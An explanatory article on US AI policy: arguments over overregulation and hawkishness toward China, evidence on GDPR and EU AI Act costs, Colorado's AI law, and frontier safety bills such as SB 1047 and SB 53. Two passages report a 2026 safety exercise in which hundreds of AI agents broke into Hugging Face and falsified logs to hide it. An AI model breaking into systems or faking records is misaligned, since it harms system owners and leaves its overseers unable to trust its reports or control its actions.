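# Overregulation of AI and hawkishness toward China: the arguments for and against

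## What do "overregulation" and "hawkish" mean in AI policy?

AI policy covers the laws, trade rules and diplomatic agreements through which governments try to shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of the dispute is over how strictly the government should regulate AI at home and how it should deal with China, the other leading AI power. On both questions, some people argue that supporters of the tougher course underrate its downsides. They say that heavy regulation may prevent much of the good AI could do, and that confrontation with China may make a dangerous technology more dangerous.

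### The technology in outline

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, code and images. Training sets the values of billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Training and running a model both take processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of these chips.

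Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and run the resulting open-weight model. Once copies are in circulation, regulators cannot recall the model and customs officers cannot stop it at a border, so open weights complicate the disputes over both regulation and China.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that defends safety rules, divides the AI industry into three layers. The compute layer is chips and data centres, the model layer is the building of AI models, and the application layer is their use in products, firms and public services, such as a hospital that uses a model to help sort patients. A law can burden one layer and barely affect the others. According to the essay, the United States leads in chips and models, while China is most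 likely to win in applications because it is already better at most advanced manufacturing.

Safety advocates, who want policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, worry about two dangers. One is misuse, such as a terrorist group getting a model's help with a biological weapon. The other is misalignment, when an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a 2026 incident that gives some idea of misalignment. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. It is debatable whether the agents had a goal of their own or only took the exercise too far, but OpenAI did not want them to act this way.

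### Overregulation as a verdict

Overregulation means rules that do more harm than good. The word already implies disapproval, so nobody defends overregulation under that name. Supporters of a particular law think it does more good than harm, and its opponents think the reverse. They disagree about how much regulation is too much and which rules go too far.

People disagreed about whether SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was overregulation. It would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them, which safety advocates thought was a reasonable precaution. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that a campaign website with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

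Whether a person considers a rule overregulation depends on their estimates of what it costs, in compliance work and in products that never appear, and how much harm it prevents. For a catastrophe, the harm prevented is a small change in a small probability, multiplied by a very large loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $1 billion a year and that the catastrophe it guards against would cost $1 trillion. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year and breaks even. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, it prevents $100 million, and its costs are ten times its benefits. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so two people can agree on what a rule costs and still disagree about whether it is justified.

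### From no rules to a pause

The options for regulation, from the loosest to the strictest, look roughly like this:

- No AI-specific rules. AI companies answer only to the laws that bind everyone. The White House proposed something close to this for the states in March 2026: under its draft framework, which National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) summarises, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but could not regulate AI development.
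- A transparency law. Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but they need nobody's approval to release a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are examples.
- Mandatory audits. An outside party checks whether a developer's safety work is what the developer claims. Astral Codex Ten expects safety advocates to ask for this next.
- Licensing. The government forbids companies to train or release a model without its prior approval. Large technology companies often support licences for powerful AI tools, National Law Review notes, whereas start-ups fear that compliance costs could bankrupt them before they make a profit.
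- A pause. Developers stop building more capable models. The campaign group Pause AI wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

SB 1047, with its compulsory tests before release, would have gone further than a transparency law without amounting to a licence.

This ordering tracks how much power a rule gives the government over a developer, but a rule's total burden depends just as much on how many people it covers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 doesn't ban any models or require anyone to get a license, but it applies to any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, these institutions must assess their systems for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. The law regulates the application layer and reaches schools, hospitals and small businesses, while SB 53 regulates a few very large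 companies at the model layer. The essay judges that Colorado's law does far more to hold AI back, though it doesn't estimate the damage and concedes that an estimate would be hard to get.

Using "AI regulation" for both kinds of law causes much confusion. A critic of the Colorado act and a defender of SB 53, for example, may not disagree about anything.

### From open trade to a state-led race

"Hawkish" is less loaded than "overregulation". A policy toward China is hawkish if it aims to deny China advanced AI, or to keep the United States ahead of it, even if that worsens relations. Many people openly support such policies. Calling a policy hawkish doesn't show that the damage to relations is too great, so critics still have to argue for that.

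Open trade is at the mild end of the range. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling chips, comes close to this position and has called export controls (government limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or AI models abroad) "misguided". David Sacks, who was Donald Trump's AI czar, made the argument on strategic grounds. Transformer reports his view that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

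Controls on a few goods are one step tougher: the government allows most trade but withholds the best products. US policy on Nvidia's processors has partly followed this approach. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the H200 was the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026, and they were ordering few of them.

Broad denial aims to keep China from getting advanced computing as a whole, including the machines that make chips. The Biden administration adopted this approach in October 2022. The Trump administration has loosened it in some places and tightened it in others, so current policy is somewhere between the two.

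Some hawks go beyond denial and favor a state-led race, in which the government also funds and helps direct the effort to win. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2024 essay, calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China.

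Engagement means favouring talks, shared safety work or agreements with China over denial and confrontation, and it too comes in degrees. Talks commit both sides to little. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. Joint statements of principle go a little further. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, mentions that precedent alongside a newer and broader statement. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in all significant military operations. The newer statement is shakier, because the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military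 systems, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

An incident channel is more practical. It would let one government tell the other that an AI system had gone wrong and that no attack was under way. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. The September agreement provides for a channel, but both governments would first need domestic rules that make the big AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other.

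A treaty with binding limits is the most ambitious form of engagement and the least likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

A government can restrict China's access to technology while also holding talks with it. On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through overseas data centres. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on conspicuously warm terms, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. "Hawkish" and "engagement" are therefore best read as describing which approach a person would put first when the two conflict.

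### The two cost claims

The strongest case against heavy regulation begins with the point that legislators write rules for AI before anyone knows which harms it will bring or which uses will matter most. Such rules do harm largely by preventing benefits. A clinic avoids AI for fear of the paperwork, or a start-up closes before making a profit and leaves the market to one big company with a good legal team. Nobody counts these losses, whereas an accident makes the news, so legislators feel far more pressure to add rules than to hold back. If AI can do for medicine and incomes what its developers expect, the uncounted losses could be enormous. Even Astral Codex Ten, which is not opposed to regulation, describes such losses in its criticism of the Colorado act. Safety advocates mostly reply that the rules they want cost little and fall on companies that can afford them.

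Opponents of hawkishness argue that an AI system that escapes its makers' control, or helps someone build a biological weapon, threatens both countries, whoever made it. Reducing that danger takes some trust between them, and denial reduces trust. A race also gives each side a reason to rush its safety work. Transformer finds no mention of superintelligence in China's main plan for AI, which is about spreading applications through the economy, and warns that treating China as a rival in a race could make it one. Hawks answer that the first country to build very powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and that damaging good relations would be a small loss by comparison.

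A person can accept both claims, one, or neither, because the first is about what a government demands of companies under its own law and the second is about how it treats another state. Astral Codex Ten defends safety rules and supports tight chip controls, while Sacks opposed safety regulation and tried to loosen the controls.

People often link the two questions, but doing so requires an extra premise. The most common link is the race argument, that regulating AI at home would let China take the lead. It works only if the law in question slows American companies enough to matter. Support for engagement with China can also lead to support for some regulation, because an incident channel of the kind Triolo describes would depend on reporting rules at home. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposes that the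 two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would make domestic regulation part of the diplomacy.

### Timeline

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on the day that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
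- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan that calls for "global dominance" and fewer regulatory barriers.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order that seeks a national AI framework and targets state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override burdensome state AI laws.
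- September 2026: The two countries hold a first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- 27 November 2026: Date set by both governments for the next AI dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

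## What do broad AI and data laws cost the businesses they cover?

A law can cost businesses and their customers in four main ways. Suppose a government requires employers to check hiring software for bias before they use it. Employers and software makers pay lawyers, auditors and their own staff to comply. Finished products are delayed while their makers complete the paperwork or answer a regulator's questions. Some firms never start, because a founder or an investor expects the rules to make the business unprofitable. And some small employers that would have saved time with the software keep reading applications by hand.

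Researchers can at least try to add up compliance spending and delays, because both leave records. For example, Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until July, after Ireland's data regulator complained that it had seen too little information about privacy. Europeans waited about two months longer for Bard, but Google improved its privacy controls before the European launch.

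Firms that never started have no accounts to inspect, so researchers have to estimate how many firms there would have been without the law, usually by looking at a place or time where it didn't apply. Uses that businesses never adopted are even harder to count, because an employer who reads job applications by hand stays in business and may not know what screening software would have saved.

These invisible losses may also be the largest. Suppose, with invented figures, a piece of software would earn its maker €50,000 a year and save its customers €500,000. If compliance costs €60,000 a year, the maker drops the product. A survey of compliance spending would then record no cost, even though the maker and its customers together lose €550,000 a year. The customers lose much less if a rival sells something similar. And if the software would have unfairly turned away good applicants, the law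 was meant to keep it off the market.

### Investment in start-ups after the GDPR

The most useful evidence on firms that never start comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The GDPR isn't an AI law, but it is broad, its fines can reach 4% of a firm's global revenue, and economists have had years to study it. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It restricts what firms can do with personal data without consent and gives people the right to see, correct and erase what a firm holds on them.

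In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) counted venture deals, which are investments in young companies, from 2014 to 2019. They compared the change in the EU after the GDPR with the change in the United States over the same period, to exclude anything that affected both equally, such as a worldwide boom in technology funding. After enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to US deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result.

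A relative fall can be larger than the absolute one. In a hypothetical example, if monthly EU deals fell from 100 to 90 while American deals rose from 100 to 120, EU deals would be 25% lower than if they had followed the American trend, though they had fallen only 10%.

The pattern of the losses makes the GDPR a likely cause. INFORMS (2021), the association that published the main study, reports a drop of about 31% for start-ups that depended more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Start-ups that sold to consumers lost more deals than those that sold to other businesses. First funding rounds, the closest measure of whether new firms get started, fell by 17.8%.

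Jia and colleagues also found that foreign investors' deals in the EU fell by 22.2%, against 12.1% for investors from the start-up's own country. A likely reason is that an American fund knows less about how a German or French regulator will apply the law, and must pay to find out or accept more risk. If so, part of the damage came from uncertainty rather than from the law's duties, and clearer guidance might have reduced it. The largest falls came in the first six months, which fits this explanation, although some lasted into 2019.

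In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) tested the result for foreign investors with a stricter comparison. They checked whether the gap between industries that rely more on personal data and those that rely less on it changed more in Europe than in the United States. This comparison removes the effect of a general slump in European technology, which would hit both groups of industries. They still found a 19.2% relative fall in data-reliant industries in funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones.

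It is hard to tell from these comparisons how much investment disappeared and how much only moved. If an American fund backs a start-up in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the EU count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so a single decision widens the gap by two deals. Europe has lost a start-up, but the worldwide total may be unchanged. Jia and colleagues describe something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country can attract investment by keeping its data rules lax, even if all of them might be better off under strict rules that applied everywhere.

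Supporters of the GDPR can add that some of the start-ups that lost funding planned to make money from personal data in ways the law was meant to stop. A count of deals includes those start-ups as losses but doesn't measure the privacy people gained.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never arrived

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied apps instead of firms in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to autumn 2019 to compare the market before and after the GDPR. About a third of the apps disappeared from the store around the time enforcement began, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

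The disappearance of old apps is the weaker finding. The apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3.3%, so few people can have missed them. Google may also have removed many of them itself. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, the store's first purge on that scale in ten years. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store barely changed when the GDPR took effect.

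Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with. They tried apps from six places outside the EU, including Japan and India, and found that between 37.7% and 50% of these disappeared within a year, against 42.1% of European apps. They conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but Google's purge was also worldwide and could also explain these numbers. Their one good piece of evidence is that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts or location, were about twice as likely as others to leave in the first quarter. Even this is ambiguous, because Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules.

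The evidence for the fall in new apps is stronger. The number of new apps per quarter had also dropped by half in Apple's store by late 2018. But the fall began before enforcement did, which could mean that developers saw the law coming or that the app boom was ending anyway.

How much the missing apps matter depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they can, a law that halves the number of new apps removes only those that hardly anyone would have used. If they can't, it also removes apps that would have been popular. Janßen and colleagues tested this by estimating how much people used each quarter's new apps. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%, and their use fell by 45.3% after an adjustment for the growing number of Android users. The similar declines suggest that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that appeared.

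The team then simulated the long-run loss in consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay. Their main estimate is a loss of about 32%. It falls to 17.5% if developers can predict even slightly which apps will succeed, and to about 13% if apps can replace one another much more easily than the team estimated. The size of the loss is therefore quite uncertain, even if the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues also allow that there may have been too many apps to begin with, because each one costs money to build and some add little to those already available.

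Developers' own accounts suggest the effect is real. In October 2019 the team surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had built an app but decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether and apps that nobody had begun.

Janßen and colleagues present their work as an estimate of the losses only, for policymakers to weigh against the gain in privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from roughly 50% to 44%, partly because of an earlier trend. Someone who values privacy highly could accept every number in the study and still support the law.

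### How much of this applies to AI

The percentages don't apply to AI laws. The GDPR raised costs, but it also cut income because apps needed consent before using personal data for targeted advertising. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Most duties in AI laws add paperwork without cutting off a source of income. Jia and colleagues warn that generalising even to other privacy laws is difficult, since governments write and enforce them differently.

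The mechanism probably applies to markets that resemble the app market, with many small firms, cheap entry and unpredictable success. Start-ups that build products on top of existing AI models fit this description well. Frontier developers, by contrast, are a handful of companies that spend billions of dollars, and they would be unlikely to leave the market over a duty to publish a safety plan. The GDPR studies are therefore a much better argument against laws that cover thousands of ordinary businesses than against safety laws for the largest developers.

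### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its most expensive part covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, grades students or decides who gets a loan. Companies that make these systems must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make sure a human can oversee the system. Organisations that use the systems have lighter duties.

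The main forecast of compliance costs comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, the EU's executive. It puts them at 17% of total AI investment costs, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2021) reports. That would be €17,000 for a system that cost €100,000 to develop.

A few months later, Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), published by the Center for Data Innovation, used these figures to estimate the cost to the whole economy. It put the cost at €31 billion over five years and projected that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. A small or mid-sized firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that at that cost, a firm with a turnover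 of €10 million and a profit margin of 10% would lose 40% of its €1 million annual profit. The same cost would ruin many start-ups, which are much smaller.

The €400,000 is mostly the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment, arguing that most companies that make AI already have such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the Center's figure was false because the Center had confused the Commission's assessment with the study behind it. Haataja and Bryson make the same criticism in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021), noting that the Commission took most of its numbers from the study but deliberately excluded some kinds of cost.

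The criticism is correct about where the figure came from, but it doesn't settle who would have to pay. An established maker of medical devices already has a quality management system, so the Act would add little to its costs and the Commission's exclusion is reasonable. The exclusion is hard to defend for a start-up with five employees, which probably doesn't have such a system.

Mueller and the Commission also disagreed about how many AI systems would count as high-risk, which makes a large difference to the total. A 17% burden on high-risk systems comes to 1.7% of all AI spending if those systems account for a tenth of it, and 8.5% if they account for half.

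Even a perfect estimate of compliance spending would leave out many of the important effects of regulation. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that Renda and colleagues calculated only compliance costs. They didn't study whether the rules would hurt small firms most, whether uncertainty would deter people, or whether consumers would come to trust AI more. The Center left deterred investment and slower adoption out of its €31 billion estimate because it couldn't quantify them. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the original study, responded to the Center by calling for sound estimates of benefits as well as costs.

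The main reply to the worry that these laws discourage adoption is that they can also encourage it by building trust. A hospital may hesitate to buy diagnostic software if it can't tell whether the software works, and patients may refuse to rely on it. If the law makes every company test and document its products, buyers have more reason to trust them and may buy more. This is plausible for medicine, where a mistake can kill someone and buyers can't easily check quality themselves, but less convincing for software whose faults a customer would notice in a week. In either case, the effect depends on whether buyers trust the required checks.

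Nobody can yet check the cost forecasts against actual costs, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. European bodies agreed on the delay in May 2026, and the law that enacted it, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

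The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats the delay as a sign of growing concern about overregulation. There was also a practical reason for it, because the technical standards for how to comply were late, and without them companies would have had to guess what the law required. Similar uncertainty may have driven foreign investors away after the GDPR. A delay gives the standards bodies time to finish, but it leaves people without the Act's protections for longer, and a company that prepared early has spent money its competitors haven't.

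The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. A developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

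The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power only on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used it yet. So far, the burden of this part of the Act has been compliance work and caution about possible fines.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act is the clearest American example of a broad AI law, though legislators replaced it before it took effect. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that helped decide matters such as hiring, lending and school admissions. It required the companies that built these systems and the organisations that used them to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from an AI system. It also required yearly assessments, notices and appeals.

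Each assessment would describe the system's purpose, the data it used, its risks of discrimination and how the user was dealing with those risks. Most users would also have had to run a risk-management programme. People could ask for the reasons behind a decision that went against them and correct wrong data, and a human would review any appeal where feasible.

Critics attacked the act's broad scope, its burden on Colorado businesses that adopted AI and the uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). The burden would have been heaviest for small users because much of the work doesn't shrink with the size of the business. A bank can spread the cost of an assessment over a million loan applications, while a firm with 60 employees that hires five people a year has to spread it over five hires. The small firm also usually bought its software from another company and has no data scientists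 who could judge whether it discriminates, so the easiest way to comply is to stop using the software.

The act excused firms with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the assessments if they didn't train the system on their own data. These firms still had to find out whether the act covered their software and, if it did, notify people and handle appeals.

A faulty hiring program can reject the same kinds of people at hundreds of companies without their knowing it, and supporters wanted the laws to prevent this. Discrimination was already illegal, but people are unlikely to sue if they don't know that software made the decision. The assessments were meant to catch such faults early, and the notices were meant to let people find out and object. A business's accounts include the cost of the assessment but leave out the benefit to an applicant who would otherwise have missed out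 on a job.

Colorado lawmakers worked on revising the state's 2024 AI act from the time it passed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). They first delayed its start from February to June 2026. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the act then faced a federal lawsuit and that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, following the recommendations of a bipartisan committee.

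Colorado's new law covers automated tools that process personal data and materially influence important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The old act also covered many business tools with a looser connection to AI decisions, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The new law drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) lists the remaining requirements as notice, recordkeeping and human review.

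Dropping the assessments makes sense if they would mostly have produced paperwork, but not if they would have caught many faulty systems. Nobody knows which, because the 2024 act's requirements never took effect. The new version relies more on individuals to notice and challenge bad decisions, so it will do less for people who lack the time or confidence to complain. It should cost small employers much less, though it still covers a wide range of businesses.

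Colorado's replacement for its AI Act hasn't removed the uncertainty either. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge from Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The state's attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules clarifying what businesses must disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), so some businesses may have very little time to prepare.

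## How heavy are the laws that safety advocates ask for?

Safety advocates mostly ask for laws much narrower than Colorado's AI Act or the GDPR. Three states have passed the kind of law they want: California with SB 53 in September 2025, New York with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. All three are transparency laws, though Illinois also requires audits. Advocates were more ambitious when they asked for California's earlier SB 1047, a considerably heavier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

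All four cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model needs extra safety testing. Only a few companies can afford that much compute. The three enacted laws also apply most of their duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
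|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spend over $100 million on compute for one model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
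| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |

### What the enacted laws require

The three enacted laws are close copies of one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared template that already works as a national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state.

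SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to lower the risk and how it keeps thieves from copying the weights. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outsiders were involved. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any risks from models it uses internally. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them.

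A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control.

Under SB 53, each developer sets its own safety standard, and the state can fine it for breaking that standard but not for setting a low one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise little. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves less room for this, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while in California they only have to describe how they approach it.

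The duty to report incidents is narrow too. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and presumably cost far less than $1 billion. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents' false logs counted as deceiving OpenAI itself, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute. A law this light costs little, but it may miss many of the warning signs that legislators would want to know about.

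### Must a developer wait before release?

Delay could easily cost a developer more than any other part of a safety law. If rivals overtake a new model within a year, a developer that waits six months for a permit loses half of the time when the model would earn the most.

None of the four laws requires a permit or a waiting period. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, and the New York and Illinois texts use the same words.

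The closest thing to a permit is the disclosure statement required in New York and Illinois. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement is mainly a list of the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and neither text lets officials reject it because a model looks dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

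SB 1047 would have caused some delay. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to test a model for its ability to cause "critical harm" and put safeguards in place before releasing it. Critical harm included mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. No official would have reviewed the model before release, since the developer's statement of compliance was due up to 30 days afterward. But the bill forbade release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the developer would have had to judge that itself, knowing that a court might later disagree.

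### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an early version that would have created a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. The version that the legislature passed in August dropped that body but was still demanding. It required developers to have a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and security good enough to resist sophisticated attackers before training began. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check who their biggest customers were and whether they planned to train a covered model.

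OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and so did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Besides the race with China, their main objections concerned liability, open-weight models and start-ups.

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts work out case by case. No court had decided what that means for a model that can discuss virology with anyone. A company that guessed wrong faced damages and civil penalties. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the penalties could reach $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat. Some critics also thought it wrong in principle to hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible for what criminals do with it.

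Supporters replied that people could already sue developers for negligence, and that the large penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill invented a new kind of liability, but a weaker one to concerns about the amount of litigation, because the bill gave the state's attorney general a long list of written duties to sue over.

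The objection about open-weight models was stronger. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would make developers afraid to publish their weights, partly because they can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. That fixed the shutdown problem but not the underlying one, because a developer also had to consider what modified copies of its model might do, and anyone with some skill can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, publishing its weights would probably have been illegal.

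Many supporters would call that the right result, since nobody can recall a model's weights after release. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which protected models that only repeat what is in textbooks. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold, so the bill mainly threatened future open models.

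The bill posed little direct threat to start-ups. It covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on compute to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one (train an existing model further on new data). Starting in 2027, state officials could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but they could not have lowered the dollar amounts. Start-ups had a better argument about indirect effects, because many of them build products on open-weight models that larger companies give away, and they would be harmed if those companies stopped.

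Wiener accepted several amendments in August, some of them at the request of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude:

- The new regulator for frontier models disappeared. A nine-member board would instead have approved regulations that an existing agency wrote.
- Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, where an earlier draft had demanded "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
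- Civil penalties replaced criminal ones for lying to the state about safety.
- The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties for poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat.
- The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning protected smaller companies that adapt someone else's model.

Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Wiener's main reply on cost was that the bill only wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports. The companies had promised much of the safety testing, but they had not volunteered for penalties worth a tenth of their training compute. A voluntary promise is also less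 of a burden than a law because a company can drop it.

In his veto message, Newsom gave mostly different reasons from the industry's. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so even a large system's basic functions would have to meet strict standards. But he shared the industry's worry about curtailing innovation.

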